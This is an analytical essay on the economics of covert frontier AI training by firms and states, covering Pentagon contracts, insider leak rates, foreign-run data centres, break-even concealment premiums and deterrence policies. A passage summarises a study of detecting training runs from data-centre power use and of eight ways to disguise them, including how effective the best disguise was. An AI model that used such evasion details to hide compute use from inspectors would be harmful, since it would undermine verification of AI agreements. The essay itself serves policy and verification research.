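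Some of what the public knows about the Pentagon's AI contracts came from a lawsuit. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of heavily redacted contract documents that The Intercept obtained under freedom-of-information law. They cover deals from July 2025 with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and one later contract for OpenAI's classified work. Despite the redactions, they showed that the military wanted a model with "minimal refusal rates", as Biddle (2026) reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*.

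In the 2025 deals, the companies agreed to build prototypes. Each deal was worth up to $200 million, or 7 to 40% of the cost of one frontier training run, so it wouldn't have paid for a new frontier model.

The Pentagon has also discussed letting companies train military versions of their models on classified data. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* describes a plan to do this in a secure data centre, where the Pentagon would keep ownership of the data and company staff would rarely see it. Until then, models could read classified data but not be trained on it, according to The Decoder. Adapting a copy of an existing model normally takes far less computing power than the original training run, so this isn't frontier training either.

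Equipment for larger classified AI projects may be coming. *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026) reports that CoreWeave, which rents chips to the biggest AI labs, will run its cloud inside secure government facilities. The contractor Leidos will handle security approval, which Constantin considers the real constraint, rather than chips.

### Who is still deceived under a classified contract

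Suppose an American lab trained a frontier model for the Pentagon under a classified contract. The EU AI Act's military exemption would cover the model, though the lab would have to notify the European Commission if it later sold a civilian version in Europe. California's SB 53 lets a developer redact its published documents to protect national security, as long as it explains the redactions and keeps the full text for five years. The law also appears not to apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract.

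An AI lab training a model under a classified contract could report the financial results to investors without disclosing the model. SEC rules bar companies from putting classified information in their filings, but companies still have to report their financial results. In July 2025, for example, the defence contractor Lockheed Martin announced a $950 million loss on a classified aircraft programme without identifying the aircraft.

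An audit firm can assign staff with security clearances to check the bills. But American securities law lets the head of a national-security agency, acting on presidential authority, give a company a written exemption from some bookkeeping and internal-control duties. The exemption lasts a year unless the agency renews it, and the agency must send a yearly summary to the congressional intelligence committees. The company's directors may know less than those committees, because a board can formally bar members without clearances from seeing classified information.

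Without an international agreement, this run wouldn't be covert in the sense used here, because the Pentagon would know about it and the other authorities would have no right to the classified details. It therefore doesn't belong in the comparison, however little the public knows about it.

If the lab also used the model to improve its commercial products, though, it couldn't rely on the contract to withhold everything about that use from regulators in California or Europe. If it used the contract as an excuse to do so, its case would be ordinary covert training by a firm.

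Under an agreement that limited training, other governments would have a right to know about a training run, but the firm's contract with the state would hide it from them. In that case, the analyst should start from the state's 25% chance of exposure over two years and adjust it for the people the state has to recruit.

### Recruits who are used to speaking

Governments depend on private labs partly because they have fallen behind the labs. In September 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, said that relying on a single model had been a mistake (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The Pentagon had by then moved about 90% of its classified work from Anthropic to other companies' models. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Anthropic's Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems, which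 couldn't yet run AI agents.

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* reports a forecast of whether the government would take over development itself. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, brought together six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy for a three-hour online workshop. They estimated the chance that a government-led project would build the first AI system that makes research on better algorithms and model designs ten times as fast. The estimate assumed that someone in the United States would build that first system by the end of 2035.

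A project counted as government-led only if the government acquired the finished model and decided when training started and stopped. Regulating a private run or buying a model afterwards didn't count.

The participants first made their own estimates, then saw data on 35 earlier American technologies and one another's reasoning. After a discussion, they made final estimates. Their median probabilities averaged 34%, and their 90% intervals averaged 11 to 61%. The experts averaged 40% and the forecasters 28%.

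| Form of government-led project | Probability |
|---|---|
| Consortium of several labs | 14% |
| One private contractor | 9% |
| One government lab | 4% |
| Private lab nationalised during the project | 4% |
| Private lab compelled by law | 3% |

Only 4 of the 34 percentage points are for a project carried out entirely in one government lab. Four participants said government labs were far behind the companies in computing and especially talent.

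The sample was small, with only 26 people invited and eleven taking part. If one participant had answered 22 points higher, the average would have risen by two points. The discussion also changed few minds, so the final figure is mostly an average of what the participants already believed. A simple model based on the historical data, with equal weight for all five groups of past technologies, gave a higher estimate of 59%, although governments had led only 23% of the historical AI projects.

 

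Four participants argued that a slow-moving government might miss a system that arrived within a few years. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have given 2028 as the date for fully automated AI research, which strengthens this argument and suggests a figure below 34%. The forecast also covers projects that a government would announce openly, so it isn't an estimate of how likely secret training is.

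A state that recruits from private labs hires people who are used to objecting in public. Google has already lost several such employees over its classified contract with the Pentagon. The research engineer Sofia Liguori resigned from Google DeepMind in October 2026 over the company's military work (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). She had stopped working the day after Google announced the deal in April, using sick leave and holiday. She spoke to the BBC even though, she said, she wasn't allowed to criticise Google for the rest of her life (王, 2026, *我为自己的工作感到羞耻*).

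The researcher Andreas Kirsch left the same month. Collins (2026) reported in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’* that a Google director had left in June over the contracts. Turner describes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* fighting the deal from inside the company before leaving.

None of them revealed a secret training run, and people who object this strongly would probably refuse to join one. Resignations can therefore leave a project with a more loyal staff. But the project also loses skilled people, and one workshop participant warned that nationalising a lab could backfire for this reason. Another noted that military control might exclude foreign nationals such as Liguori, an Italian living in London.

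The leak rates used earlier give a rough idea of the effect. Suppose a project has 200 insiders, half of them career officials with a yearly leak rate of $3\times10^{-5}$ and half of them recruits from AI labs with a rate of $4\times10^{-4}$. The chance that staff expose it within two years is 8%, compared with 1% if all of them were officials. This difference raises the state's overall chance of exposure from 25% to about 30%. The 30% figure is probably an upper estimate, since the recruits would have passed background checks and could go to prison for talking.

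Companies may also write contracts that let their own staff see what the government does. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a cloud-only system with OpenAI's safety controls and security-cleared OpenAI staff involved. Google seems to have less access. Kirsch told the BBC that Google appeared to know little about how the Pentagon uses its AI and to be unable to veto those uses. A lab that trained a banned model would know about the training under either arrangement, but under OpenAI's, more people outside the government could notice how the government used the model.

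### When the government backs the breach

A company might also break an international agreement because its government ordered it to or chose not to stop it. Either way, the company would have little to fear from prosecutors at home.

Whether a state directed a company's secret training or only tolerated it still matters abroad. Under the general rules of international law, a state is responsible for conduct that it directs or controls. If it only tolerated the training, other governments would have to show that it had failed to enforce the agreement, and it could blame the company. The state would then lose less, but the company would have a weaker claim to compensation.

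Staff would also be more likely to talk about a run that the government merely tolerated, because the run wouldn't be classified. If 200 insiders leaked at the ordinary rate for AI companies, the chance of a staff leak would be 14%, which would bring the overall chance of exposure to about 35%.

The case of Toshiba Machine, a Japanese toolmaker, shows that foreign penalties can exceed domestic ones. In the early 1980s the company secretly sold the Soviet Union machines for making quieter submarine propellers, in breach of export limits agreed by Western allies. Kongsberg, a state-owned Norwegian arms maker, supplied the controls. Neither Japan nor Norway is known to have ordered the sale. But when an employee of a trading firm involved in the deal reported it in 1985, Japan's trade ministry accepted Toshiba Machine's denials.

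The case became public in 1987 after pressure from the United States. A Japanese court fined Toshiba Machine ¥2 million, about $16,000, and gave two managers suspended sentences. The US Congress barred the company's products from the American market for three years and restricted federal purchases from its parent, Toshiba, whose chairman and president had already resigned.

Other governments can also cut off a company's suppliers. In April 2018 the United States banned American firms from supplying ZTE, a partly state-owned Chinese telecoms company that had broken the terms of an earlier sanctions settlement. ZTE stopped its main operations within weeks. But the Chinese government helped it negotiate, and the United States lifted the ban in July after ZTE agreed to pay $1 billion and put another $400 million in escrow.

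Managers are at risk mainly when they travel. In December 2018, Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of the Chinese company Huawei, at Vancouver airport. The United States had requested the arrest, accusing her of misleading a bank about business in Iran. She spent almost three years on bail in Vancouver before returning to China. A manager who stays in their home country may face no foreign penalty beyond frozen assets.

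Refusing to take part could also hurt a firm. China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations to support state intelligence work, and the US Defense Production Act lets the president make companies accept and prioritise certain orders. After Anthropic insisted on limits for surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, a designation the company is challenging in court. The dispute did not concern secret training, but it shows that a firm's lawful alternative, $D$, can be worth less when the request comes from the government.

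### Whose staff run the data centre

Many states host data centres that foreign companies run. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, reviewed 775 data-centre projects outside the United States to find out how often this happens. They asked an AI search tool the same question about each of 193 countries, checked the results by hand, and found projects in 123 countries. The search ended in the third quarter of 2024 and included planned and existing sites.

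The study recorded the nationality of each project's operator, meaning the company that ran the site or provided cloud services there. Few projects disclosed their computing capacity, so the study used investment as a substitute. The projects had a total value of $360 billion.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
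| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic, outside China | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | Negligible | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies ran fewer than a fifth of the projects, but these made up almost half of the total value. If the projects with no identified operator resembled the rest, the American share of investment would be about 75%.

Richardson and colleagues combined their 48% with an estimate that the United States hosts 54% of the world's computing capacity. This gave the American government a possible legal claim over 76% of the total:

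$$0.54 + 0.46\times0.48 \approx 0.76$$

The result is very rough. The 54% comes from a survey of the largest data centres, which may not represent all computing. Chinese projects are also probably underreported, which would make the American share look too high. And a legal claim doesn't guarantee control, since the host country may have its own claim and the company may resist both.

Still, a host government that wanted to train a model secretly in a foreign-run data centre would have to hide the run from the people who operate the chips. Those people work for a company whose home government may be able to demand its records. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, for example, American authorities can require a provider to hand over data it controls even if the data is stored abroad. The host could threaten local employees with prison but would have much less power over engineers and managers at the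 company's headquarters.

In 2025, for example, the Emirati company G42 agreed to build Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt data centre that OpenAI and Oracle would operate. The Emirati government could order the two companies to leave, but their sudden departure would itself alert the United States.

A foreign government might learn about the run without telling anyone. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury secretly used subpoenas to obtain payment records from SWIFT, a Belgian company with a data centre in the United States. Newspapers revealed the programme only in 2006. If a party to an AI agreement discovered a run this way, the run would no longer be secret, even if the host still believed it was.

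The middle power considered earlier had a 40% chance of exposure over two years. If the operator independently had a 50% chance of exposing the run, the total would rise to 70%. The operator's chance could be higher if its government required it to report large runs, and lower if it only rented out the building. A state can avoid this risk by using a domestic operator, but the review linked only 11% of investment to domestic operators outside China.

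### Scoring a mixed actor

The table gives inputs for an American lab and a middle power, using the central loss estimates from earlier. The lab's $10 billion is a year of lost sales in Europe, assuming, as before, that Europe provides a fifth of its revenue.

| Actor | Deceived party | Chance of exposure in two years | Loss if caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab with a classified contract, no agreement | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |
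| Lab with a classified contract, in breach of an agreement | Treaty partners | 30% | $33 billion for the state, $10 billion for the lab |
| Lab whose government tolerates a breach | Treaty partners | 35% | $10 billion for the lab, up to $33 billion for the state |
| Middle power using a foreign-run data centre | Treaty partners | 70% | $26 billion for the state |

The state and the lab each have to decide whether the run is worth it. A lab that is free to refuse will want a fee that covers its costs, its expected loss and whatever it could have earned from other work. If $L_f$ is the lab's own loss if caught, compensating it for the risk adds

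$$\Delta m = \frac{pL_f}{C}$$

to the state's concealment premium. With a 30% chance of exposure and a $10 billion loss, the compensation would be $3 billion. That adds 1 to $m$ for a $3 billion run and 6 for a $0.5 billion run, far more than the cost of clearances or a secure building that the state can reuse.

The analyst should leave the lab's $10 billion out of the state's own $L$, because the fee already includes it. A government can avoid paying this compensation by forcing the lab to take part, but it would then depend on unwilling staff to keep the secret.

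## Working out the premium at which each would give up

Suppose a firm, a great power, and a middle power that imports its chips are each considering a secret frontier training run that would cost $2 billion if declared. That figure is within the earlier range of $0.5 billion to $3 billion. The other inputs below are illustrations, in billions of dollars.

| | Firm | Great power | Middle power |
|---|---|---|---|
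| Value of the model if it stays secret, $V$ | 20 | 100 | 40 |
| Lawful alternative, $D$ | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Loss if caught, $L$ | 30 | 50 | 80 |

With a 10% chance of detection, the firm has a 90% chance of keeping a model worth $20 billion, an expected value of $18 billion. Subtracting an expected loss of $3 billion and the $10 billion it could have made lawfully leaves $5 billion. The firm could spend up to that much on the covert run, which is 2.5 times the declared cost, so its break-even premium is 150%.

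| Step | Firm | Great power | Middle power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value of the model at 10% detection | 18 | 90 | 36 |
| Minus the expected loss | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Minus the lawful alternative | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Most it would spend on the run | 5 | 65 | 18 |
| **Break-even premium at 10% detection** | 150% | 3,150% | 800% |
| Most it would spend at 50% detection | −15 | 5 | −30 |
| **Break-even premium at 50% detection** | Would not hide | 150% | Would not hide |
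| **Detection chance at which it gives up with no premium** | 16% | 52% | 23% |

The largest single cost of secrecy found so far is a cluster with no use after the run, which adds roughly 500 to 900%. With a 10% chance of detection, that cost alone would stop the firm and might stop the middle power, but the great power could pay it several times over.

### How much of this rests on evidence

The estimate for the cost of the run has the best support, although the high end of its range comes from a trend line. The detection probabilities come from comparable cases, mainly corporate fraud and secret weapons programmes. The loss estimates draw on legal maximums, precedents such as Volkswagen and Iran, and guesses about how customers and governments would react. The values for $V$ and $D$ are based on judgement.

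The break-even premium depends most on $D$ and $V$, the inputs with the least evidence. With a 10% chance of detection, adding $1 billion to $D$ lowers the premium by 50 percentage points, and adding $1 billion to $V$ raises it by 45. Adding $1 billion to $L$ lowers it by only 5.

The losses in the illustration are also higher than the earlier central estimates. The next table keeps $V$, $D$ and $C$ the same but uses the estimated detection probabilities over the life of the secret, first with the illustrative losses and then with the central estimates.

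| | Firm | Great power | Middle power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of detection | 18% | 25% | 40% |
| Break-even premium with the illustrative loss | Would not hide | 2,030% | Would not hide |
| Estimated loss if caught | $3.5 billion | $33 billion | $26 billion |
| Break-even premium with the estimated loss | 190% | 2,240% | 80% |

Whether the firm and the middle power would give up depends on which loss estimate the analyst accepts, so both are close to the point of giving up. The great power isn't close in either case. It would give up if it expected to lose $238 billion, the earlier high estimate, but that figure assumes other countries would accept the cost of imposing heavy sanctions on it.

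### Which policy moves which actor

An analyst can start from the estimated losses and detection probabilities and change one input at a time to see what each policy might do. The sizes of these changes are assumptions, except for the tripled leak rate, which is based on the difference between healthcare and other industries in how often employees reveal fraud.

| Measure | Assumed effect | Firm | Great power | Middle power |
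|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new measure | | 190% | 2,240% | 80% |
| Whistleblower rewards | Insiders are three times as likely to talk | Would not hide | 2,120% | 30% |
| Larger fines | The firm pays $15 billion instead of $0.5 billion | 60% | 2,240% | 80% |
| Chip tracking | Detection rises by 10 percentage points for states | 190% | 1,570% | Would not hide |
| Pre-agreed sanctions | States lose twice as much | 190% | 1,830% | Would not hide |
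| Licensed training | $D$ rises by $5 billion | Would not hide | 1,990% | Would not hide |

None of these measures alone comes close to deterring the great power. Even with all of them in place, its break-even premium would be about 600%.

### Rewards and power meters

Whistleblower rewards work well against the firm because most of its risk comes from its own staff. Tripling the leak rate raises its total chance of detection from 18% to 38%, just above the 34% at which it would give up. Rewards do much less against a state, whose security-cleared staff rarely talk. The table also overstates their effect on a state, since a government that was breaking a treaty is unlikely to let its employees collect a reward.

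Technical monitoring could raise the chance of detection further, at least in data centres that inspectors know about. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, designed a detector that needs only a power meter outside the operator's control. Chips in a large training run typically alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, which gives the site's power use a regular rhythm. When the operator didn't try to hide the training, the detector found at least 96% of runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

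The researchers then tried eight ways of disguising the run. The most effective one hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the detector still caught at least 87% of the runs. With this disguise, the operator also needed 93 to 267% more computing to get an equally good model.

That is one of the few concealment costs anyone has measured. The firm's break-even premium of 190% falls within that measured range, so the cost of the disguise might deter the firm even if the detector failed. An 87% chance of detection would stop all three actors, including the great power, which would give up at 59%.

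Kimpson and colleagues used simulated power data and measured the extra computing only in small-scale training. Other work with a regular rhythm can also set off the detector. At the study's false-alarm rate of 0.1% per day of observation, checking 1,000 innocent sites daily would produce about one false alarm a day, so inspectors would need a second way to check.

The price of verification hardware is unlikely to be the main obstacle to its use. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising the AI Futures Project's plan for a deal between the United States and China, estimate that it might add 0.1 to 1% to the cost of a new data centre, or $38 million to $380 million for a gigawatt site costing $38 billion. But the hardware does nothing at a site inspectors haven't found, so good monitoring of known data centres makes hidden ones more attractive.

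### Chip tracking

*How to Catch a GPU* argues that tracking chips will hold up better than searching for hidden sites. As training methods improve, a dangerous run may need fewer chips and fit in a smaller site that is harder to find. Inspectors could still follow each new chip from the factory, so they would have to search only for chips hidden before the agreement began.

Congress is considering a limited version, the Chip Security Act, which would require exporters to check where advanced AI chips are, using methods such as inspections, company statements, or signals from the chips. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirement "potentially infeasible". Nvidia, one of its members, privately told Representative Bill Foster that it could meet the requirement, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite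 Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia never put this in writing.

The bill is one of three on chip security that senators may add to the annual defence bill. On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for adding a set of chip measures (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

How much the act would raise $p$ depends on which checks the Commerce Department chooses. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that inspections are optional and only "periodic" in the version a House committee passed in March. If the owner knows when inspectors are coming, it can move the chips back in time. The department would also have up to a year to introduce the requirement.

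The middle power would be affected most. It gives up when its chance of detection reaches 42%, only about two percentage points above the earlier estimate, and it can't replace imported chips with its own. The act covers chips that companies export or move within foreign countries, so it wouldn't apply to an American firm training in an American data centre.

The act would come late for China. Epoch AI thinks smugglers had already brought in roughly 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, which could do a $2 billion run in about nine weeks if the state could gather them in one place. Export controls also haven't made smuggled chips prohibitively expensive. According to CNAS, one smuggler reportedly handled a $120 million order for servers containing 2,400 H100s, or $50,000 per chip. A complete cluster costs $30,000 to $50,000 per chip at the prices used earlier.

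### Fines and sanctions agreed in advance

A larger fine lowers the firm's break-even premium, but not by much while detection is unlikely. With an 18% chance of detection, the firm would need to expect a loss of about $24 billion before it gave up. That is $21 billion more than the central estimate, or 14 times the maximum European fine. If whistleblower rewards had already raised that chance to 38%, a loss of about $1 billion would be enough.

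Research on other kinds of rule-breaking supports this. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026) models a company that copies a competitor's AI by training on its answers, and is more likely to get caught the more text it copies. The paper proves that a regulator can deter copying without enormous penalties if detection is reliable. But it also finds that the penalties leave users worse off.

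*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a numerical example from Indian data protection. A company can save 100 million rupees a year by ignoring the rules, but risks a fine of 2.5 billion and a reputational loss of 1 billion. The company complies if the chance of a breach that the regulator detects and punishes is above 2.9%. The paper concludes that the regulator's capacity to detect breaches matters more than the size of the fine.

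The Indian company could lose 35 times what it saves. In the original illustration, the firm hiding a training run could lose about six times what it gains, even counting the value of the model. Its threshold is therefore 16%, and the advice to concentrate on detection applies only partly to it. If the penalty is $1 million, as in California, raising it still matters.

Fines don't apply to governments, but other countries could agree on sanctions before anyone cheats. They wouldn't need to be much heavier than the middle power already expects. With a 40% chance of detection, it would give up if it expected to lose $30 billion instead of $26 billion. The great power would have to expect to lose about $212 billion, or 1% of its GDP.

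Agreeing on sanctions in advance could also bring them sooner. The most damaging sanctions on Iran came about ten years after the exposure of its Natanz plant. A leader who discounts the future by 10% a year would treat a $100 billion loss ten years away like a $39 billion loss today. Automatic sanctions could therefore more than double the deterrent effect without being harsher, provided governments imposed them.

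### A better lawful alternative

Unlike the other measures, making the lawful option more attractive works even if inspectors never find anything. An extra $1 billion in $D$ lowers the break-even premium by 50 percentage points whatever the chance of detection, while adding the same amount to the firm's loss if caught lowers it by 9 points when the chance of detection is 18%.

The firm would give up hiding if $D$ rose from $10 billion to about $14 billion. A regulator might achieve this by approving training runs faster, if slow approval made the lawful option less valuable. Faster approval would do the public little harm, but only if the process still caught dangerous models. A regulator that approved everything would also remove the reason to train covertly, but the public would lose its protection against those models.

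States would need a different offer. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, as Astral Codex Ten describes it, companies can keep training and selling models in the jointly inspected data centres, up to a capability limit that the United States and China set and raise together. Other countries that follow the rules get access to the models, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth.

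The middle power is again close to giving up, since $D$ would have to rise only from $10 billion to $11.6 billion, but it would also have to believe the offer. *Sovereign by necessity?* compares AI with satellite navigation, where Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems to avoid depending on the American one. It argues that promises of access are never fully credible, even between friendly countries, and are weaker for AI because the companies that own the models also answer to shareholders and creditors.

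Suppose the offer is worth $15 billion if the larger powers honour it and $5 billion if they don't, because the middle power has neglected its own AI industry in the meantime. The middle power would then accept only if it thought the larger powers were at least two-thirds likely to keep their promise.

The great power would need a lawful alternative worth $65 billion instead of $20 billion. Shared progress could lower that figure, because a secret model is worth less when similar models are openly available. If $V$ fell from $100 billion to $60 billion, a lawful alternative worth $35 billion would be enough. An agreement that mainly slowed everyone down would raise the figure.

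Existing policy already offers China a lawful but not especially attractive route to some chips. Under the January 2026 rule, Nvidia's H200 chips must first pass through an American testing laboratory so that the United States can collect a 25% tariff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) argues that the rule will depend on credible audits inside China, where American leverage is limited. A buyer who doubts that anyone will check has less reason to pay the tariff.

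### Raising costs buys time

Some measures deter covert training mainly by making it more expensive. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a framework RAND published in August, explains why this has a limited effect. In the framework, each actor compares the value of an AI capability with the cost of acquiring it. Export controls and limits on cloud access raise that cost, but they change the decision only for actors who were already close to giving up.

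If controls doubled the cost of a covert run, adding 100 percentage points to the premium, the middle power would give up because its break-even premium is only 80%. The firm might also give up if secrecy was already costing it nearly as much as the run itself. The great power, whose break-even premium is 2,240%, would barely be affected.

The effect also wears off. Once a developer has shown that a capability is possible, the cost of reproducing it tends to fall as chips and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads. More actors then find the capability worth having, and enforcement may eventually cost more than governments can sustain.

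A dollar spent on AI chips buys 49% more performance each year, so better chips alone would undo a doubling of the cost in about 21 months. If the value of the capability and the rules stayed the same, the middle power's break-even premium would rise from 80% to about 170% within a year.

This applies to an actor that wants a model with a fixed level of ability, such as one good enough to help design a weapon. An actor that wants to keep up with the frontier faces rising costs instead. Controls may therefore keep a country behind the leaders for much longer than they keep it from reaching a particular dangerous capability.

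Sytsma recommends enforcement methods whose cost grows slowly as the number of actors rises. Tracking chips from a few factories probably qualifies, but interviewing staff at every suspected project doesn't. The time gained should go into defences against the harm itself, especially control of the other things an actor needs to turn an AI capability into an attack. Those things may stay scarce after the models become cheap.

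### Where the sum could mislead

The $100 billion value for the great power stands in for things nobody can buy or sell, since governments may want a model for military superiority, prestige or survival. The result depends on the number chosen. If the model were worth $30 billion, the great power would give up at a 13% chance of detection. If it were worth $1 trillion, the chance would have to reach 95%.

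The analyst can partly avoid this problem by calculating how much the model must be worth for hiding it to pay. With a 25% chance of detection, a $33 billion loss and no extra cost for hiding, that figure is about $40 billion. Judging whether a government values the model above that figure is easier than choosing an exact value. But some governments may put no upper limit on the model's value. An article in War on the Rocks notes that some nuclear agreements depend partly on both sides accepting parity, which a race for a lasting monopoly on AI might not allow.

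A country's leaders decide whether to run a secret project, and they may gain from one even if the country loses. Suppose the middle power's leader takes full credit for the model but personally cares about only a fifth of the damage from sanctions. The chance of detection needed to deter the project would then rise from 42% to 62%. Sanctions on the leader's own money and travel could be more effective than their small effect on GDP suggests. Similarly, the threat of prison can deter a firm's executives more than its effect on the firm suggests.

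An actor decides based on its own estimate of the chance of detection, which may be wrong. If rewards raised the firm's real chance of being caught to 38% but its executives still believed it was 18%, they would expect to gain nearly $4 billion by hiding. The firm would actually lose about $1 billion on average compared with obeying the law, and the rewards would have helped catch some violations without deterring this one. The dispute over chip tracking could have a similar effect, because a smuggler who believes the industry association has less reason to worry about being caught than one who believes Foster.

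Intelligence agencies can't deter a project with detection methods it doesn't know about, but revealing those methods may help the next project avoid them. Vague warnings could still work, because an actor that thinks its chance of detection is equally likely to be 10% or 70% should behave as if it were 40%. That would be enough to deter the firm.

The formula is also weak because it treats the premium and the chance of detection as separate, when an actor can often pay more to lower its risk. Cutting the chance of detection by 10 percentage points would be worth up to $2.4 billion to the firm, $6.6 billion to the middle power and $13.3 billion to the great power. A rich state might therefore choose to pay a very high premium, so an expensive covert project isn't necessarily close to being abandoned.

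The most serious objection is that the value of obeying an agreement depends on whether a state expects its rivals to obey it too. Suppose compliance is worth $20 billion to the great power if its rival complies, but leaves it $40 billion worse off if the rival cheats. If it thinks both are equally likely, $D$ falls to −$10 billion. Other states would then need an 81% chance of detecting its covert run to deter it, up from 59%.

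Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model this problem with two countries that can either develop AI cautiously or race. Let $A$ be the value of getting there first, $B$ the value of coming second, and $c$ the harm to both countries if either one races. A cautious country facing a racing rival comes first with probability $x$, which is below one half. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance. Racing against a cautious rival then pays if

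$$(0.5-x)(A-B) > c$$

For example, if coming first is worth $100 billion more than coming second and $x$ is 30%, racing raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 70%. That increase is worth $20 billion, so caution would be better if the shared harm were greater than that. But if the rival is already racing, both countries face the harm anyway, so racing is always better. Two countries that would both prefer caution can still end up racing because neither trusts the other.

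The model assumes that both countries have the same information and payoffs, but real governments often don't. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds an even worse result in a simple game between the United States and China. Cooperation produces the most economic growth, but in the dominant outcome each country sabotages the other. Adding the risks of misuse and loss of control to the game could make cooperation possible.

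Good verification would help both by raising a state's own chance of detection and by raising $D$, because it reassures the state that its rival is complying. Both effects are missing when detection falls behind. In their model of nuclear proliferation, Allison and Herzog assume that two or three more states might secretly seek the bomb if AI made weapons easier to build and weak detection made them fear their rivals. In the scenario where AI is moderately disruptive, this assumption raises the risk of undetected proliferation over ten years by more than a third.

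A large investment in detection cuts that risk by 64%. In the scenario with the most powerful AI, the risk starts much higher and the same investment cuts it by only 37.5%. If the technology for building weapons improves fast enough, restricting supplies or reducing states' reasons to want the weapon becomes a better choice in the model than spending more on detection. For covert training, the equivalent measures are chip controls and a better lawful alternative.
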